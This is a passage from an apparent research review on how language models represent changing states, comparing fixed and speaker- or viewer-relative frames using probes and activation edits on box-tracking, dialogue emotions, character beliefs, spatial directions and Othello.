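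Oh and Demberg traced the information by copying activations between versions of a text that differed in one box or object. The identity of the answer moved directly from the object's original mention to the last token, while information about the boxes moved separately, through the swap sentence and the question. This suggests that the model did not rewrite the contents of Box A at the swap, since the object's identity should then have passed through the swap sentence too.

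They also copied the activations at the full stop after the swap from a text with a different outcome. If those activations held the complete new state, copying them should change the answers for all three boxes, but it affected only the box in the original question. Copying the activations at the last token had a stronger effect for every box. This comparison is weaker evidence for the redirected pointer than it may seem, because by the last token the model has already processed the question and is about to produce the answer, so copying those activations should have a large effect under any explanation. The new state could also be spread over several words of the swap sentence, in which case copying the activations at the full stop would transfer only part of it.

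The evidence for matching tags varies between models. In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg altered the tag in the query vectors of the relevant attention heads, and the heads' strongest attention moved to the other pair in 47% of cases. When they altered the tags in the key vectors instead, it moved in 31%. If the heads match tags, altering both should cancel out, and the figure did fall to 12%, close to the 6% for random changes. In Gemma-3-12B, altering the query had no more effect than a random change on this measure. In the Llama models, only altering the key vectors had much effect, and altering both didn't cancel it out. All four models may redirect a pointer, but only Gemma-2-9B clearly shows the predicted matching.

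### Probing for all the boxes at once

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested directly whether the last token contains the whole state. Their texts describe seven boxes and then put objects in, remove them or move them, up to 12 times. Every text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At that last "the", Tang and colleagues trained three kinds of linear probe on CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama trained further on code:

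- Local probes predict whether an object is in the box that the question concerns.
- Global probes predict which of the seven boxes an object is in, or that it is in none.
- Mention probes predict whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

For objects that appear in the text, the local probes reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%), while the global probes stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). The mention probes did well. If the model had an Othello-like table of boxes, the global probes should score much higher than 30%, even though they choose between eight answers instead of two. The last token seems to hold the contents of one box and a list of objects without their boxes. We would expect such a list if attention had added tagged objects together in one vector.

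Tang and colleagues also looked for updates earlier in the text by probing at the box number in each operation for the contents of that box so far. On CodeLlama, these probes found only 29% of the objects that were there, and 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. On Llama-3.1-70B, they found 51% of the objects, and 15% of their predictions were correct. The local probes at the last token of CodeLlama found 63%, and 57% of their predictions were correct.

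The models' poor performance on the task weakens this evidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama listed the right contents for 12.6% of non-empty boxes after one relevant operation, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8% on a set that included empty boxes. With two examples, Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.3%, but Tang and colleagues ran the probes without examples. A model may lack a complete state just because it tracks the boxes poorly. Another test by Tang and colleagues avoids this problem by using only texts that the models answered correctly. If a model applied the operations one after another in successive layers, a box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers, but they found no such order.

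### Removing an object from every box

The models' mistakes also suggest that they don't keep an updated table. When a text removes an object, the models seem to attach a "removed" tag to the object itself, whatever box it was in. Tang and colleagues found that this tag lowered the object's rank among the possible answers even when the question concerned a different box. Erasing the tag at the object's token brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not.

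A tag of this kind works as long as each object exists only once and the text removes it only from the box it is in. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts that break these conditions. The table restates them with the key and boxes of the earlier example and shows how often the models wrongly left out the key:

| Text | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in Box A. Remove the key from Box C. | Box A | 84% | 49% |
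| There is a key in Box A and another in Box C. Remove the key from Box C. | Box A | 56% | 27% |
| The key is in Box A. Remove it from Box A and put it in Box B. | Box B | 62% | 1% |

The instruction in the top row makes no sense, and a human reader might also suspect a mistake and take the key out of Box A. The other texts are clear, and a model that updated a table of boxes would have no special difficulty with them, so CodeLlama's errors on them are good evidence that it uses the cruder tag. Llama-3.1-70B almost never fails when the key returns in another box. A permanent "removed" tag can't explain this, so the model must also use the order of the operations or have some other way to cancel the tag.

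Adding an object seems to work much like an opening description. "Put the pen into Box A" binds the pen to the box, and the model later retrieves the pen through the same directions in activation space that it uses for objects from the opening sentences. When an object moves, the model combines removal and addition by tagging the object as "removed" and linking it to its new box.

### Models trained to track every object

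Transformers can learn to compute a complete new state when their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to predict the final position of every object after a series of rearrangements (permutations). Some of the models had already been trained on ordinary language.

One way to solve this is to apply the changes in order. If the box text continued with a swap of Box B and Box C, the contents would go from key, cup, hat to cup, key, hat and then to cup, hat, key. This takes one step per swap, and a model has a limited number of layers. A faster way is to combine neighbouring changes before applying them. Together, the two swaps move the contents of Box A to Box C, those of Box B to Box A, and those of Box C to Box B, whatever those contents are. Combining changes in pairs reduces eight swaps to four rearrangements,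 then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps.

Li, Guo and Andreas found two algorithms in the trained models. The *associative algorithm* resembles this combination in pairs. The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Three objects can stand in six orders, and an even number of swaps can lead to only three of them, so this shortcut rules out half the answers. The model then uses a combination procedure to choose among the rest. Even a task that requires the complete state therefore doesn't by itself determine how a model computes that state.

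Tang and colleagues suspect that their models did nothing similar because the box texts name each object in the operations that affect it, so a model can find most of the answer by searching the text for the right names. A swap of two boxes doesn't name the objects, but Oh and Demberg's models had to handle only one or two swaps. Redirecting one pointer is also enough to answer a single question.

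### Whole boards and single boxes

Othello-GPT has to assemble a new board at each position, much as a language model assembles the contents of a box at the question, so the two are more alike than they first appear. They differ mainly in how much they assemble. The next Othello move can depend on almost any square, whereas the next word after "Box A contains the" depends on one box.

If this explanation is right, a language model should encode more of the state in one place when the next word depends on more of it. Researchers could test this by comparing probes after "Box A contains the" with probes after "The only empty box is Box", which can't be completed without checking every box. They would need a model that reliably completes both kinds of sentence correctly, and probes that can find an encoding by order of mention as well as by box name, since a linear probe can fail because of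 how its labels are defined, as black/white probes do on Othello-GPT.

However, language models do some of the computation before the question appears. In Oh and Demberg's experiment, the full stop after the swap already contained information that affected the answer for one box. Li, Cao and Cheung's planning task also shows that a model can combine an object's location with the agent's position and keep only the result. A model can therefore use both retrieval and updating, and probes at one token position can't measure how much it relies on each.

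A model that writes out its reasoning can also put an updated state into the text and look it up when producing later tokens. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because each written step covers a shorter stretch of text, over which the tags stay strong. But written reasoning doesn't always follow the order of events. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) examined texts in which entities move along a line by a given distance. Models tended to add up all of one entity's moves before turning to the next entity. With swaps, where the result for one entity depends on another, the weaker models failed to update the state coherently.

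## Speaker-relative and fixed frames in large language models

In the box texts, the key is in the same place no matter who asks about it, so a fixed frame is enough. Othello-GPT's player-relative frame depends on three conditions: both roles follow the same rules, the roles change often, and the model can infer the current role with little computation. Only some kinds of text meet these conditions, so if the argument is right, language models should use different frames for different facts.

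### What the three conditions predict

Dialogue is the kind of text most like Othello. Speakers take turns, a name or label usually shows whose turn it is, and feelings such as anger affect wording in roughly the same way for every speaker. A model should therefore represent a feeling as belonging to the present speaker or the other speaker, rather than to Alice or Bob. This is less certain for chatbot conversations, because developers train the model further to give the assistant a particular character, so the user and assistant roles no longer follow quite the same rules.

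A city's location doesn't depend on who is speaking, so geography should have a fixed frame. The frame for words such as "left" and "in front" is harder to predict. These words follow the same rule for every viewer, but a model has to compute which way the viewer is facing, and each time the viewer turns, that computation needs another step.

| Facts | Same rules for each role? | Role changes often? | Role easy to infer? | Predicted frame |
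|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings of two speakers | roughly | yes | yes | relative to the present speaker |
| Beliefs of characters in a story | roughly | irregularly | sometimes | tied to each character |
| Locations of cities | no role involved | no | not needed | fixed |
| Left, right, in front, behind | yes | depends on the text | not after several turns | fixed by default |
| Othello games in a prompt | yes | every move | yes | relative to the player to move |
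| Chess games in a prompt | not for pawns | every move | yes | uncertain |

Most of the evidence is older than these predictions, so its agreement with them is weaker support than a successful forecast would be. The results on place names fit a fixed frame, but lists of separate names could not have revealed a speaker-relative frame.

### Two speakers' emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence on dialogue comes from Anthropic's research on its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how the model represents 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each character an emotion at random. For each emotion, they built four probes from the model's activations, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and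 whose turn it was.

The four probes can distinguish a fixed frame from a speaker-relative one. In a fixed frame, the model would have one direction for the Human's anger and another for the Assistant's, and each should stay the same whoever is speaking. In a speaker-relative frame, the directions for the two characters should swap at every turn.

| Probes compared | Fixed frame | Speaker-relative frame | Result |
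|---|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion on Human turns, Assistant's on Assistant turns | different | same | highly similar |
| Human's emotion on Assistant turns, Assistant's on Human turns | different | same | highly similar |
| One character's emotion on their own turns and on the other's | same | different | nearly orthogonal |

All three results match the speaker-relative frame. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", both in a plain transcript and in a story told by the Assistant. They found no significant sign of directions reserved for either the Human or the Assistant, but they can't rule them out. At least for emotions, the Assistant's special role doesn't seem to have led the model to represent it differently from the Human.

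The model also seems to change roles as soon as the text does. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings should differ from those in a suitable reply. The emotion readings at the end of the user's message hardly correlated with those at the colon after "Assistant" (0.11). The readings at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the message. The sample is small, but the colon comes before the first word of the reply, so a role label alone may be enough to cause the switch.

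### How this differs from "mine" and "theirs"

An Othello disc has only one owner, so "mine" and "theirs" are alternatives. Two speakers can both be angry, so the model has to represent two answers at once. In a simplified form, the part of its activations that concerns anger is

$$h = a_{\text{present}}\,p + a_{\text{other}}\,o$$

where $p$ and $o$ are the two nearly orthogonal directions for anger, and each $a$ is 1 if that speaker is angry and 0 otherwise.

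A linear probe for "the Human is angry" should fail on this code for much the same reason black/white probes fail on Othello-GPT. When only the Human is angry, the activations contain $p$ on the Human's turns and $o$ on the Assistant's, and the reverse when only the Assistant is angry. The probe would therefore have to change its weights from turn to turn. Training such a probe on both speakers' turns would be a good check on the result, unless the model also computes the combination separately, as in Marks's experiment with Alice and Bob.

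The two sets of directions have a similar internal arrangement. In both, for instance, emotions that are close in meaning have similar directions. The Classic and Iago boards in MetaOthello also shared an arrangement but used different directions, though in that case a rotation confirmed the match.

The present-speaker directions are weaker evidence for a relative frame than the other-speaker directions. Sofroniew and colleagues derived their original emotion vectors from short stories and describe them as "local", meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. These vectors resemble the present-speaker probes more than the other-speaker probes. A model could therefore produce the present-speaker result by representing the emotion of the passage it is processing, without assigning that emotion to a speaker. This explanation fits the other-speaker directions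 less well, because they carry information about one speaker's emotion while another is talking.

However, the other-speaker directions may partly encode the present speaker's reaction. The direction for "the other speaker is angry" is closest to the present-speaker directions for "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). For a nervous other speaker, the closest are "impatient" and "grumpy". Next-token prediction could favour such a mixture, since another person's anger mostly affects the current speaker's words through the reaction it causes. But the "sorry" direction accounts for only about 13% of the squared length of the "angry" direction, so no single reaction explains most of it. Some of the overlap could also come from the dialogues, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and may have made the more natural pairs of emotions more convincing.

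An appendix describes a causal test of the distinction. The researchers gave the model the message "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply with each type of vector. The present-speaker vector for "afraid" produced a plea for help, while the other-speaker vector produced reassurance. The other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology. Some replies were incoherent, such as the one for the other-speaker "surprised" vector, which welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership. The results suggest that the two sets of directions have different effects, but the evidence is limited to one prompt and a sample reply for each of 12 emotions.

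The experiment also steered only the Assistant's reply. To test whether the frame is speaker-relative, an experimenter could add the same other-speaker vector while the model writes the Human's turn. If it is, the Human should react as if the Assistant were angry. If the vector instead means "the Human is angry", the Human should sound angry.

The model doesn't appear to keep each speaker's emotion active throughout a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to detect a speaker's emotional state even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. It worked on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content. In texts about two people with different emotions, one person's emotion became readable again when the text later mentioned that person. This resembles how language models retrieve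 the contents of a box, and suggests that outside dialogue the model ties emotions to particular people.

All of this evidence comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which its own developer studied using generated dialogues. After pretraining, the model was trained further as an assistant. The researchers expect that it learned its emotion representations mostly from pretraining, and their story-based vectors responded similarly before and after the further training. But they used only those vectors in the comparison, so it doesn't show that the pretrained model already had the speaker-relative arrangement.

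### Interacting agents in small transformers

With synthetic agents, researchers can check a model's representation of each participant against a known answer. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on sequences from two simple agents. Each agent receives the other's action as input, updates its hidden memory and then acts. An ideal predictor has to infer both memories from the actions.

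These inferences can stay separate even though the agents influence each other. An agent's memory depends only on what it received and what it did, and the sequence shows both. If the uncertainties about the two memories are independent at the start, they therefore remain independent:

$$\eta_t = \eta_t^{(1)} \otimes \eta_t^{(2)}$$

Here $\eta_t^{(1)}$ lists the probabilities of the first agent's possible states, and $\eta_t^{(2)}$ does the same for the second agent, whose state also includes the action it is about to take. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. If both agents have three memory states and the second has three actions, a joint code needs $3 \times 3 \times 3 - 1 = 26$ dimensions, while separate codes need $(3 - 1) + (3 \times 3 - 1) = 10$.

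The trained transformers used separate codes. Linear probes on the final layer recovered the beliefs about each agent with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left the other unchanged. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and the ideal new prediction. Some other processes they tried were harder to steer.

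Each agent has its own subspace, so the frame is fixed rather than speaker-relative. The three conditions would predict this, because the two agents followed different rules. A better comparison with Othello would use two identical agents that take turns, with one token per action. If the argument is right, the subspaces should then represent "the agent about to act" and "the other agent", and the two agents should swap subspaces after every token.

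Text also leaves out much of what people see and do, whereas these sequences recorded every action. Ehrlich and colleagues found that a coarser record of actions can disrupt the separate codes and force the model to use more dimensions. For example, if a reader doesn't know whether Ann told Bob a secret, what Bob knows and how Ann expects him to behave are both uncertain, and learning one would help the reader infer the other.

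### What a character believes and what is true

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for a distinction in Mistral-7B between what is true in a story and what a character believes. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then trained linear probes on individual attention heads, some to predict whether the statement was true and others to predict whether Noor believed it.

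Noor's belief has the same mathematical form as the colour of an Othello disc. Let $y$ be $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, and let $s$ be $+1$ if Noor saw the swap and $-1$ if she didn't. Then she believes the statement when

$$sy = +1$$

A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined $s$ and $y$ in some way.

Many heads encoded whether the statement was true, but most predicted Noor's belief no better than chance. A group of heads in the middle layers predicted her belief with more than 80% accuracy, so the combination seems to be available there. Given Marks's results, this accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the combination.

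Zhu and colleagues therefore edited the heads' activations and asked the model what the character believed. The table shows the share of correct answers when the character saw the change and when they missed it, along with the share of stories in which the model answered both versions correctly:

| Edit to Mistral-7B | Saw the change | Missed the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
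| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Editing along the direction that best represented the character's belief alone had almost no effect, but editing along a direction that contrasted the belief with the truth nearly doubled the share of stories with two correct answers. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the contrasting direction raised accuracy from 47% to 74% when the character missed the change, but the share of stories with two correct answers rose only from 37% to 38%. The edit may mostly have made DeepSeek-7B more likely to answer with a false belief in every story.

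Zhu and colleagues call the true situation the model's own belief, which is why their title refers to "self and others". This distinction between self and others differs from the one between present and other speakers, because the reader of a story doesn't take turns with its characters. Each story also has only one main character whose belief is in question, so a direction for "Noor's belief" could equally represent "the main character's belief" or "the belief of whoever the statement concerns". Separating these possibilities would require stories in which two characters miss different events.

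Models may also represent characters' beliefs less reliably than they represent the facts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Bortoletto and colleagues extended this work to more models and found that representations of an all-seeing observer's view stayed fairly stable when they varied the prompt, while representations of other people's beliefs changed even with variations that should have made no difference.

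### Left, right and the standard heading

Whether an object is to the left or right also depends on a product. Suppose a viewer on a grid faces either up the page (the positive $y$ direction) or down it. Objects with a larger $x$ coordinate than the viewer are to the right when the viewer faces up and to the left when the viewer faces down. A model that stores coordinates therefore has to combine them with the viewer's heading before it can answer "left" or "right".

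*Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) compares fixed and viewer-relative directions in text-only tasks. In one task, a model follows instructions such as "right 2, forward 1" and gives the final coordinates. In the fixed version, "forward" always means up the page. In the viewer-relative version, the traveller turns to face each new direction, so after a move to the right, "forward" means to the right. With one worked example in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B solved 99% of the fixed problems on a flat grid, but only 33% of the viewer-relative ones.

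Longer paths made the viewer-relative version much harder. GPT-4o solved every one-step problem but only 44% of four-step problems. This fits the third condition, because the model has to combine several turns to infer the current heading. Even when models worked out the new heading correctly, they sometimes moved as if the directions were fixed.

A second task asked where an object was relative to a viewer with a given heading. The scores measure how closely a model's list of directions matched the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match:

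| Model | Facing up | Facing right | Facing left | Facing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77 | 52 | 44 | 38 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 | 35 | 32 | 29 |

These two models behave roughly as if they often assumed that the viewer was facing up. For a viewer facing down, that assumption swaps left with right and front with behind. For a viewer facing left or right, it still gets one of the two directions correct when the object is placed diagonally. For example, an object to the upper right of a viewer facing right is in front and to the left, while the assumption gives "in front and to the right". The other models also mostly did best when the viewer faced up, but the order of the remaining headings varied among them.

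Not all models have difficulty with rotated frames. Gemini 3 Pro solved every problem in the main navigation tests. Further training on examples with written reasoning also raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the viewer-relative task from 33% to 82%. Its earlier errors may reflect too little training on changing headings, rather than a limit on what a model of its size can represent.

These results don't show which frame a model uses internally, because different representations could produce the same answers. A model with a fixed map could answer correctly by rotating it, and a model with a viewer-relative map could fail by misjudging the heading. A preference for facing up might come from more practice with that heading, whatever the internal frame. Models that write out their reasoning may rely on the text to track the heading. To identify the frame, researchers would have to probe for both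 "has a larger $x$ coordinate" and "is to the viewer's right" across all headings, then edit each representation to see which edit changes the answer.

### Testing both labellings on a board game

No published study seems to have used both colour and mine/theirs labels to probe how a web-trained model represents a board game. Such an experiment would be the closest comparison with Othello-GPT. It would need an open model without additional training on games, and prompts that explain the rules and list the moves so far.

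The model would first have to predict legal Othello moves better than a simple rule such as choosing an unplayed square. Otherwise, a failure to find a representation of the board would be weak evidence about frames. Models may play chess better than Othello because they have probably encountered more of it on the web, but pawns make the two sides in chess less symmetric. Chess endings without pawns would avoid most of this problem, although the prompt would have to describe the starting position.

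Prompts should also vary in how they identify the players. Calling them Black and White could lead the model to represent colour even if colour isn't useful for choosing moves. Other prompts could use names, or list the moves without identifying the players.

The probes should use the same activations for both sets of labels and cover both players' turns. Accuracy should be measured only on occupied squares, since the two labellings agree about empty ones. Three comparisons would help to interpret the scores: a baseline that ignores flips, as in Garg's study, a network with random weights, and Othello-GPT, for which the answer is already known.

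Both labellings might work if the model linearly encodes colour, ownership and whose turn it is. A transfer test would help identify the stronger code. Researchers could train a probe for black and white discs only on black's turns, then test it on white's. The probe should still work if the model uses fixed colours, but if the model uses a relative board, the probe should reverse the colour of nearly every disc, because it learned the direction for "mine" as "black".

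An intervention could then show which frame the model uses. On white's turns, the change from a black disc to a white one is also a change from "theirs" to "mine". Adding this direction to the activations on black's turn has opposite effects in the two frames:

| Disc before the edit, with black to move | If the direction means "white" | If the direction means "mine" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | becomes white | stays black |
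| White | stays white | becomes black |

The model's next moves should match the legal moves on one of these edited boards. Editing along a random direction of the same length would show how much disruption any edit causes. Researchers should repeat the probes and edits at several layers and token positions, since a language model may collect information about the board only when a prediction depends on it.

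| Outcome | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only mine/theirs probes beat the baseline, and their edits change the moves | The model uses the same frame as Othello-GPT |
| Only colour probes beat the baseline, and their edits change the moves | Fixed colours matter more than the symmetry of the rules |
| Both kinds of probe work, but only one kind of edit does | The model uses one frame, and the other may be a by-product |
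| Both kinds of probe and edit work | The model uses both frames, perhaps for different purposes |
| Neither kind of probe works, but the moves are legal | The model uses a nonlinear code, spreads the board over many tokens, or uses rules that don't need a full board |

The frame might also change with the prompt. A model could represent pieces by colour when the text names Black and White, and relative to the player whose turn it is when the text only lists moves. The frame would then depend on how the text describes the game as well as on the game's rules. Experiments on Othello-GPT could not show this because the model was trained on only one notation.
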